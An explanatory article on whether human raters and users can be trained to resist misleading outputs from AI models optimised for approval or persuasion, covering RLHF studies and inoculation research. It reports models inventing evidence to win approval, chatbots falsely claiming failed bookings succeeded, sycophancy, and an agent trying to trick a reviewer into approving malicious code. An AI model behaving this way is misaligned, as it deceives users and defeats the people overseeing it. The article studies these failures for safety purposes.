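# Can people be trained to resist persuasion by optimised AI outputs?

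## Evaluators, optimised outputs and what resistance means

Companies that develop AI systems use human judgement to train and check them. Paid workers compare a model's answers, users rate chatbot replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, testers try new versions before release, and monitors watch systems already in use. All of these people make mistakes, and some mistakes favour the system because people approve a wrong answer that looks right just as they would a right one. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether people can learn to be harder to mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, lists better education and "AI literacy" among the proposed defences against manipulation, but finds limited evidence that they work.

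An evaluator is a person whose judgement of an AI output helps train, check or act on the system. Paid raters mark or rank outputs as a job. Users give feedback in passing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this feedback costs developers nothing and tracks the satisfaction that keeps people on a platform, so developers have good reasons to want more of it. Expert reviewers examine a model before release. Overseers watch a system in operation, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides their work into monitoring (noticing that something is wrong) and intervention (having the power and the means to stop or override the system).

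### How a judgement reaches the model

Ratings shape a model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DeepMind (2017) described an early version in which a person picks the better of two clips of an agent's behaviour. These choices train a reward predictor, which then trains the agent. The person has to review only about 0.1% of what the agent does.

The procedure is much the same with language models. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward model trained to predict human ratings scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with fresh responses. This saves human effort, because raters read only a small fraction of the responses and the reward model extends their judgements to the rest. It also means that a rater's bias, such as a preference for longer answers,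 affects the scores of many responses that the rater never read.

Human ratings are usually only part of the training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals for ChatGPT, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects the resulting model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys rewards that come from other models, reference answers or automatic tests, and finds exploitable gaps in all of them. A test suite, for example, can omit a case. Better human evaluators would therefore fix only the part of the signal that comes from human ratings.

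Expert reviewers and overseers act more directly, since reviewers can hold back a release and overseers can halt an action. But their preferences can also drive selection. If a company builds several candidate versions and ships the one its reviewers liked best, it selects for the qualities those reviewers favour, including any they favour by mistake.

### Why a judge's mistakes become targets

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, writes the learned reward as r̂ and the true usefulness of a response as u. Training maximises r̂ because only r̂ is available. The error, e, is the difference between them, so r̂ = u + e, and a response can score well by having a high u or a high e.

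Suppose a rater scores answers out of ten and unknowingly adds a point for confident phrasing. A careful answer that deserves 7 gets 7, while a confident one that deserves 6.5 gets 7.5. This habit does modest harm as long as confident phrasing is equally common in good and bad answers. But each time a model is trained on a comparison like this, confident phrasing becomes more likely. Phrasing is usually easier to change than accuracy, so after enough rounds all the model's answers sound confident, including the wrong ones. The model doesn't need to represent the rater for this to happen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the effect as an example of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure) and notes that it also appears without training, when a developer samples many answers and keeps the top-scoring one.

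An evaluator's error rate on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to their error rate on optimised outputs, which are selected for their effect on people. A blind spot that affects one answer in fifty before optimisation may affect far more afterwards.

Some of the error lies in the reward model and some in the human. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example of reward model error from Atari games. Experimenters froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it, and the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Educating raters would not have fixed the frozen reward model. Fresh human feedback during training might have, because people who spotted the exploit could have marked it down.

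Education could address the part of the problem that comes from the human's own error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, rather than by training the evaluators.

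Optimisation can target mistakes that only a few evaluators make. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from users simulated by language models, as few as 2% of whom would reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged their worst impulses, while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated and their descriptions hinted at gullibility, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But it suggests that a teaching programme may raise average resistance and still leave the most susceptible people as exposed as before.

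### Persuasion and manipulation

An output is not at fault merely because it influences someone. Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice by communication, including by giving good reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reprints part of an exchange in which a person doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the World Trade Center, because it does not burn hot enough to melt steel. GPT-4 replied that steel can fail without melting, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius and jet fuel burns at up to 1,000. Researchers had instructed the model to weaken the person's belief, so the reply was an optimised output. It was also honest, and the reader could look up the figures and reject the argument if they were wrong.

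Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their reasoning, usually without their noticing. In another of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The question about the weather contains no false statement, but it works because the user does not know why the chatbot is asking.

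The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is disputed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts a person's capacity to reason. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuaders, who offer reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who deceive. This difference in terminology matters less than the word "deliberately" in the first definition, because an output can mislead people even if no person, and perhaps no AI, intended it to. It is therefore safer to judge outputs by how they influence people than by what anyone intended.

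Selective truth is the hard case. A user might ask a chatbot whether to move her savings into a certain fund and be told that the fund beat the market in three of the past five years, that its fees are below average and that its manager has twenty years' experience. Every statement is true, but the answer leaves out that the fund lost a third of its value in each of the other two years. If the fund's own salesman had given this answer, she would have known to ask for the rest, and most people would call it persuasion. Presented as neutral advice, it deceives her about what sort of answer it is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also emphasises concealment, contrasting an open advocate, whose case can be judged on its merits, with a manipulator, who pursues an objective that the user has no reason to suspect.

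The example matters for teaching because the user could verify all three statements and still make a bad decision. She would have to ask what was missing, which is a different skill, and a harder one because she must already know something about funds to guess the answer.

### Where the pressure comes from

A person may instruct a model to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions with Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. One set of participants talked to a model told to use specific manipulative techniques. Another set talked to a model given a covert goal and told not to invent misinformation or deceive. This second setup is close to the case of the fund. The model behaved manipulatively when prompted to, and it changed participants' beliefs and choices.

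A model may also mislead people in pursuit of an aim without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to trick a human reviewer into approving malicious code during a test, but the reviewer refused. The testers had set the task, but the agent itself chose deception as a way to complete it. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent took the situation to be real.

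Training can also reward persuasiveness by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' approval, then withdrew it within days. Paid raters are open to the same effect. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which RLHF led models to mislead such raters on factual and coding questions.

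Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, observe that users may mistake manipulative responses for personalised or helpful advice, whether the influence came from training or from a prompt. The two cases differ in how much search lies behind the output. A model instructed to persuade uses techniques it already has, whereas many rounds of training on human approval in effect test a great many outputs on the model's judges and keep what worked. People who resist instructed persuasion in an experiment may therefore still fall for outputs that training has fitted to their own mistakes.

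### Resistance as better discrimination

Resistance must mean the ability to keep telling good outputs from bad ones when some process has selected those outputs to win approval. An evaluator who rejects everything will never approve a wrong answer, but is of no use. Someone who dismisses relevant evidence as readily as irrelevant remarks has not become resistant in this sense.

Psychologists have a standard tool for the distinction, signal detection theory. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the evaluator approves. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines them:

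d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false approval rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 90% gives about 1.28, and 20% gives about −0.84.

Behind the formula is a simple picture. Right answers vary in how convincing they look to the evaluator, and so do wrong ones, which gives two overlapping bell curves. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, on the assumption that both are equally wide. At zero the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong at all. The evaluator also has to draw a line somewhere and approve whatever looks more convincing than that. The position of the line is the response bias, a general readiness to approve or reject. Moving the line changes both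 rates and leaves d′ where it was. (Some works, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) among them, count a caught error as the hit. The value of d′ comes out the same.)

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. Before training, she approves 63 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Training A teaches her to see flaws she used to miss, while Training B only makes her more suspicious.

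| | Right answers approved (of 70) | Wrong answers approved (of 30) | Hit rate | False approval rate | d′ | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 15 | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 78 |
| After training A | 63 | 6 | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 87 |
| After training B | 47 | 6 | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | 71 |

The evaluator starts with 78 correct verdicts, having approved 63 right answers and rejected 15 wrong ones. Both kinds of training raise the number of wrong answers she catches from 15 to 24, so testing her only on wrong answers would make the two look equally good. But training B also leads her to reject 16 right answers that she used to approve. Her d′ is unchanged, and she makes more mistakes than before training. If her verdicts are used to train a reward model, it will learn from 23 right answers marked as bad, up from 7.

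Overall accuracy is a better measure than the catch rate, but it can also mislead because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the mixture is reversed, so that 30 answers are right and 70 wrong, the rates in the table give 62 correct verdicts for the untrained evaluator and about 76 for the merely suspicious one. Training B now looks like a success, although it has not made the evaluator any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the same dependence for people who take advice from an AI system. A readiness to accept advice helps when the system is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two ways of presenting AI assistance can produce equal performance but change how much evidence people demand. An experiment on resistance therefore has to include both good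 and bad outputs and report both rates.

Researchers and commentators disagree about how far people can gain this kind of discrimination and how best to supply it. One position is that resistance can be taught, for instance by inoculation, which shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique with an explanation. A second is that people already resist most persuasion because, as Simon argues, their attention is hard to win and their settled views are even harder to change. A third is that training cannot keep up with an optimiser, which will exploit whatever mistakes evaluators still make after training. A fourth is that live help works better than preparation. Its supporters can cite Smith and colleagues, who found that warnings during a conversation reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards a manipulative chatbot's hidden goal by 78%.

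## How optimising for approval or persuasion produces misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in training on human ratings, and a model can improve on one without improving on another. Correctness (C) is what the developer wants, but establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for routine use. Human approval (H) is the verdict of one person with limited time. The proxy score (P) comes from an automatic substitute for that person, usually a reward model trained on such verdicts. Training directly raises only the proxy score.

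The error in the learned reward, which the previous section wrote as a single term, therefore has two parts:

P − C = (P − H) + (H − C)

P − H is the proxy's failure to match people's judgements, as with the frozen Atari reward model. H − C is the error in those judgements, as when evaluators approved the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. A model that exploits H − C fools people as well as the proxy. This is harder than exploiting P − H, because the model gets no direct signal from H during training. A trick that raises the proxy score fools people only if they and the proxy share the same weakness. But a proxy trained on human verdicts is likely to share it, because it inherits biases such as a preference for confident phrasing.

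*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, illustrates the problem with a household robot. Its designer wants a tidy house but rewards it for reducing visible clutter, so it might push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. A householder who glanced in from the doorway would also approve, because the glance and the reward both cover only what is in view. Teaching the householder to open the cupboards would narrow H − C, but it would change the robot's behaviour only if the householder's better judgements were then used to set a new reward.

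### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces unintended sophistry, meaning that a model gets better at making wrong answers look right without anyone intending it. If it does, approval should rise more than correctness, and people should accept a larger share of the wrong answers.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a puzzle. Both tasks had an independent way to check correctness. Three to five readers without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question, and each program was run through an average of 34 unit tests (small checks that a program gives the right output for a given input). The models were Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder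 for programming, both small models with 7 billion parameters.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, each against a different reward model. One reward model was specific to the task and imitated human judgements of arguments about such passages. The other was general and imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked. Because the evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This crude proxy correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

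The team hired evaluators with relevant experience. For reading, it chose 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For programming, it chose 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Recruits first judged ten practice items, and the team dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while programmers could earn $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence but only $1 for a wrong one. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

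Wen and colleagues found that approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed (see table). They calculated false approvals only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in approval | False approval rate, before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
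| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. The last column also suggests that they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve answers. Right and wrong answers were about equally common, so a greater willingness to approve would by itself have barely changed the share of wrong verdicts, but on the reading questions that share rose by 7 to 16 percentage points.

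Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Carelessness therefore does not explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result is not due to a few gullible people.

The evaluators' written reasons indicate how RLHF changed the models' outputs. Before RLHF, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument. After RLHF, it stuck to one answer, picked or invented quotations and statistics that seemed to support that answer, and made subtler errors about cause and effect. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer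 of the errors that evaluators usually looked for first, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

A control run suggests that the proxy was the cause. Wen and colleagues repeated the training, rewarding correctness itself, and tested the outputs on 160 of the items. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the proxies. The reading model's explanations remained unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for improving them, and readers often chose "not sure". Programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

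Evaluators had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or several thousand words, so few could have read a whole passage. The readers who wrote the answer key had no time limit and agreed on answers, which suggests that more time would help a good deal. But those readers did not see a polished argument for the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' time or skill, so the experiment does not show how often a careful reader with an hour would be misled.

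### Flaws in the training set-up

Researchers often cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the study, but they noticed that its reading model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They checked the published code and found two problems with the reading task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

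The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check whether the answer was right. The model under training received only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. The model under training could therefore seldom do better than guess, and it earned its reward by arguing well for its guess.

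The researchers then reran the training with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but restored the shortened stories, accuracy again stayed close to chance. So most of the improvement came from giving both models the full story, which they needed to tell whether an answer was correct.

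*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the critique as posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power. They also describe intention as a matter of degree. One commenter objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and that readers had taken it that way. The objection is fair, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly hide the evidence from both the model and the reward model scoring it.

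The re-examination covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time might still argue very persuasively when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues report that "reward hacking" disappeared once they restored the shortened stories, but they define it as a rising proxy score with falling accuracy. That definition excludes a model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more convincing, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

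The programming result is more reliable, though it also has problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why evaluators found it hard to read. But passing two easy tests is some evidence that a program is correct, and rewarding programs for passing them resembles what developers do.

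The measurements of people still hold, whatever caused the wrong answers. Experienced evaluators with a few minutes each and money at stake accepted many more wrong answers after the models had trained on a proxy for approval. The experiment is also still good evidence for the narrower claim that training rewards plausibility when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to settle the question. It no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF usually has this effect, and the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is not an estimate of what happens in a commercial product.

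### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger, and they accept that production systems have gone wrong in this way, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. They argue that paid raters and users are different sources of feedback, and that evidence about one may not hold for the other. Carroll, one of the critique's authors, also co-wrote the study by Williams and colleagues on training with users' feedback.

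Williams and colleagues give a reason to expect users to be easier targets than paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. But it can learn a good deal about a user from their messages and adapt its approach to that person. The difference is smaller when paid raters chat with the model themselves.

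Their method mimics what a company could do with the ratings it already collects. They began with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, and each conversation received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An algorithm that learns from such single ratings then updated the model, and the cycle was repeated with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the algorithm could draw only on random variation in the model's own replies. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

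Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model screen the conversations and remove any in which the chatbot had behaved badly, whatever rating the user had given. In the booking simulation, the screening stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the screening model to recognise as misconduct. When a judge catches only blatant tricks, subtler ones become the best remaining way to earn approval. Because the screener was an AI system, the experiment did not test whether trained people would have caught the subtler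 behaviour.

Running the same loop on real people would have been expensive and, with themes such as drug use, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues instead cite the human evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues to support their results, but they wrote before the re-examination, and that support is now weaker.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with a broader measure of misleading language. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% on the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of language that the study tracked also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The advice about the fund in the previous section is an example of paltering, and a fact-checker would pass it because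 its statements are true.

### Training for persuasion itself

A developer can also make persuasion the explicit target. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference, in percentage points, between the participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

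Their main training method resembles the selection among candidates described earlier. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the open-source models' effect on opinion by 2.3 points. The effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for selection to help much. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

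Prompting also made the model more persuasive. Of the eight instructions the researchers tried, the most effective told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive, a gain of 27%. Hackenburg and colleagues put the largest relative gain from further training at 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

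Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They judged 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to push the figure down:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time with other instructions.
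- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published how its training differed.
- Selecting replies with the reward model cost the open-source models 2.2 points of accuracy.

Making false claims does not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Models seem to persuade by supplying a lot of apparent evidence, and its quality falls as they produce more.

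This complicates any plan to teach people to spot falsehoods. In the combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Roughly 30% of these, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average condition. Somebody who caught all of them would still face about 15 accurate claims, all picked to favour the same side. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the ability to produce information this quickly could let AI outdo even elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests that comparison.

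However, political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so we can't tell from the size of a shift how much of it was a mistake. Some participants may have sensibly changed their minds because they learned something true. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot in their own time.

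More training towards persuasion does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused requests to write persuasively, and then on arguments written to persuade. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which adjusts a model directly on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions more. The 835 participants, all in the US, reported their opinions on ten public issues before and after reading either neutral texts or texts from GPT-4 or one of these models.

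The persuasive arguments raised opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model, which is usually considered a small effect. Preference optimisation added a further 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and GPT-4's texts changed people's opinions no more than the neutral texts did.

These findings are almost the reverse of those by Hackenburg and colleagues, who gained nothing significant from imitation and a good deal from a reward model of people's reactions. Differences in method could explain this. In the earlier study, the reward model chose among a dozen fresh replies at every turn of a live conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues adjusted their model once and then showed people fixed texts. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose among versions of their model by having another AI system judge coherence rather than persuasiveness, so they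 may have missed a setting that would have worked better. The strength of the pressure on an evaluator therefore seems to depend on the details of the method, and training on human feedback does not always produce a highly persuasive model.

The models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and many were small even then. How newer systems would change the results is unclear. A stronger model can produce the right answer more often, and the corrected reading experiment suggests that training can then reward it for giving that answer. On tasks that are still too hard for it, a stronger model would be better at making a wrong answer convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive when the later training was the same. But GPT-4.5, one of the largest they tested, made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time in one experiment, about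 as often as a model with 8 billion parameters.

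## The case that resistance can be taught

People who think training can work point out that misleading messages tend to reuse the same techniques. Nobody can prepare an evaluator for every false claim, but she might learn to recognise a recurring trick, such as the invented quotations that Wen and colleagues found in their reading model's arguments.

In 1961 the American psychologist William McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis published the first study of what McGuire called inoculation. In the study, people who had already met weakened arguments against one of their beliefs were less affected by a later attack on it (summarised in Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023). McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies before a real infection.

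Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and Stephan Lewandowsky have since applied inoculation to online misinformation, where it is often called prebunking. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues explain that they prefer prebunking to correction because corrections don't reach everyone who saw the false claim, people are often slow to believe them, and the claim can keep some of its influence even after it is corrected.

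Anastasia Kozyreva and Ralph Hertwig study how people make decisions and are interested in strengthening people's own competences. Their paper with Lewandowsky, *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), presents inoculation as a way to build a general ability to see through manipulation, especially where fact-checking is costly or unavailable. Evaluators of AI systems often have no fact-check to consult, because the model has only just written the answer.

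### How inoculation works

An inoculation begins by warning people that someone may try to mislead them. The warning should make them feel vulnerable, which psychologists call threat, so that they have a reason to prepare. They then see a weakened example of the misleading message, too feeble or silly to persuade them, and a refutation that explains what is wrong with it. Some versions also have people apply the explanation to new cases, and some explain the technique before showing the example.

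A lesson can prepare people to resist one claim or a persuasion technique. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, call these issue-based and technique-based inoculation. An issue-based lesson might warn people to expect the claim that a certain vaccine skipped its safety trials, and then describe the trials that took place. A technique-based lesson might teach the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if nobody could choose both. Someone who has learned it can question a headline claiming that we must either improve schools or deal with street crime, even if the lesson never mentioned either topic.

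Technique-based lessons suit evaluators better, because trainers can't know which claims a model will make. Trainers also don't have to settle what is true before teaching them. But for the same reason, spotting a technique doesn't tell a rater whether an answer is right. Calm answers can be wrong, and a rater who marked down every emotional answer would make a new kind of mistake by penalising some correct ones.

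Lessons also differ in how much the learner does. In passive inoculation, she reads or watches someone else's refutation. In active inoculation, she works out the arguments herself or writes misleading messages. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* compares this to people generating their own antibodies. McGuire expected the active form to protect people better.

In 2010 Banas and Rains published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier experiments) covering 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people changed their attitudes less under attack than either people with no preparation or people who had only read more arguments for their existing view. The protection was no weaker against arguments the inoculation lesson had not covered than against those it had refuted. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, calls this "umbrella protection" and draws on it in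 a plan for teaching people about AI.

Evaluators need this kind of protection because they will always meet new arguments. But these experiments measured how well an attitude survived an attack, whether or not the attack was right, so a person who ignored a sound correction would also count as resisting. *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested whether protection also extends to entirely different topics, and found that it did for two of the three untreated topics.

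### The Bad News game

The best-known active version is *Bad News*, a free browser game that researchers developed with the Dutch media platform DROG. Players start as anonymous internet users and build a fake-news empire, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. In about 15 minutes they practise six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotions, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

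Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, compared how about 15,000 players rated posts before and after playing the game. Ratings of misleading posts fell by an average of 0.52 standard deviations. But the players had chosen to take part and there was no control group, so some might have rated the posts lower the second time even without playing.

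Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned just under 200 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes. Before and after playing, everyone rated the reliability of 18 invented misleading posts on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among *Tetris* players. The difference was 0.60 standard deviations, so the average *Bad News* player's scepticism increased more than that of roughly 73% of *Tetris* players. The posts differed from the examples in the game, so the players had learned more than a list of answers. They also became more confident in their ratings, but only if they had become more sceptical of the posts.

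However, every post in the test was misleading, so a player who had come to distrust everything would have done very well. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) added more true posts and found that the game reduced belief in those almost as much as in the misleading ones. But Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* discusses a reanalysis of 33 inoculation studies, which found that people got better at telling true content from misleading content, with no general rise in suspicion.

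### The video experiments

Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on a passive version of five videos, each about 90 seconds long. Each video covers one technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating, or ad hominem attacks (attacking a person instead of their argument). It warns viewers, explains the technique and shows harmless examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

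The researchers tested the videos in six experiments with about 6,500 people in the US. Participants watched either one of the videos or, as a control, an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The researchers measured the gap between the ratings of the two kinds, so a viewer who simply rated every post lower would have shown no improvement. The table gives the improvement over the control group in standard deviations. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

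| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

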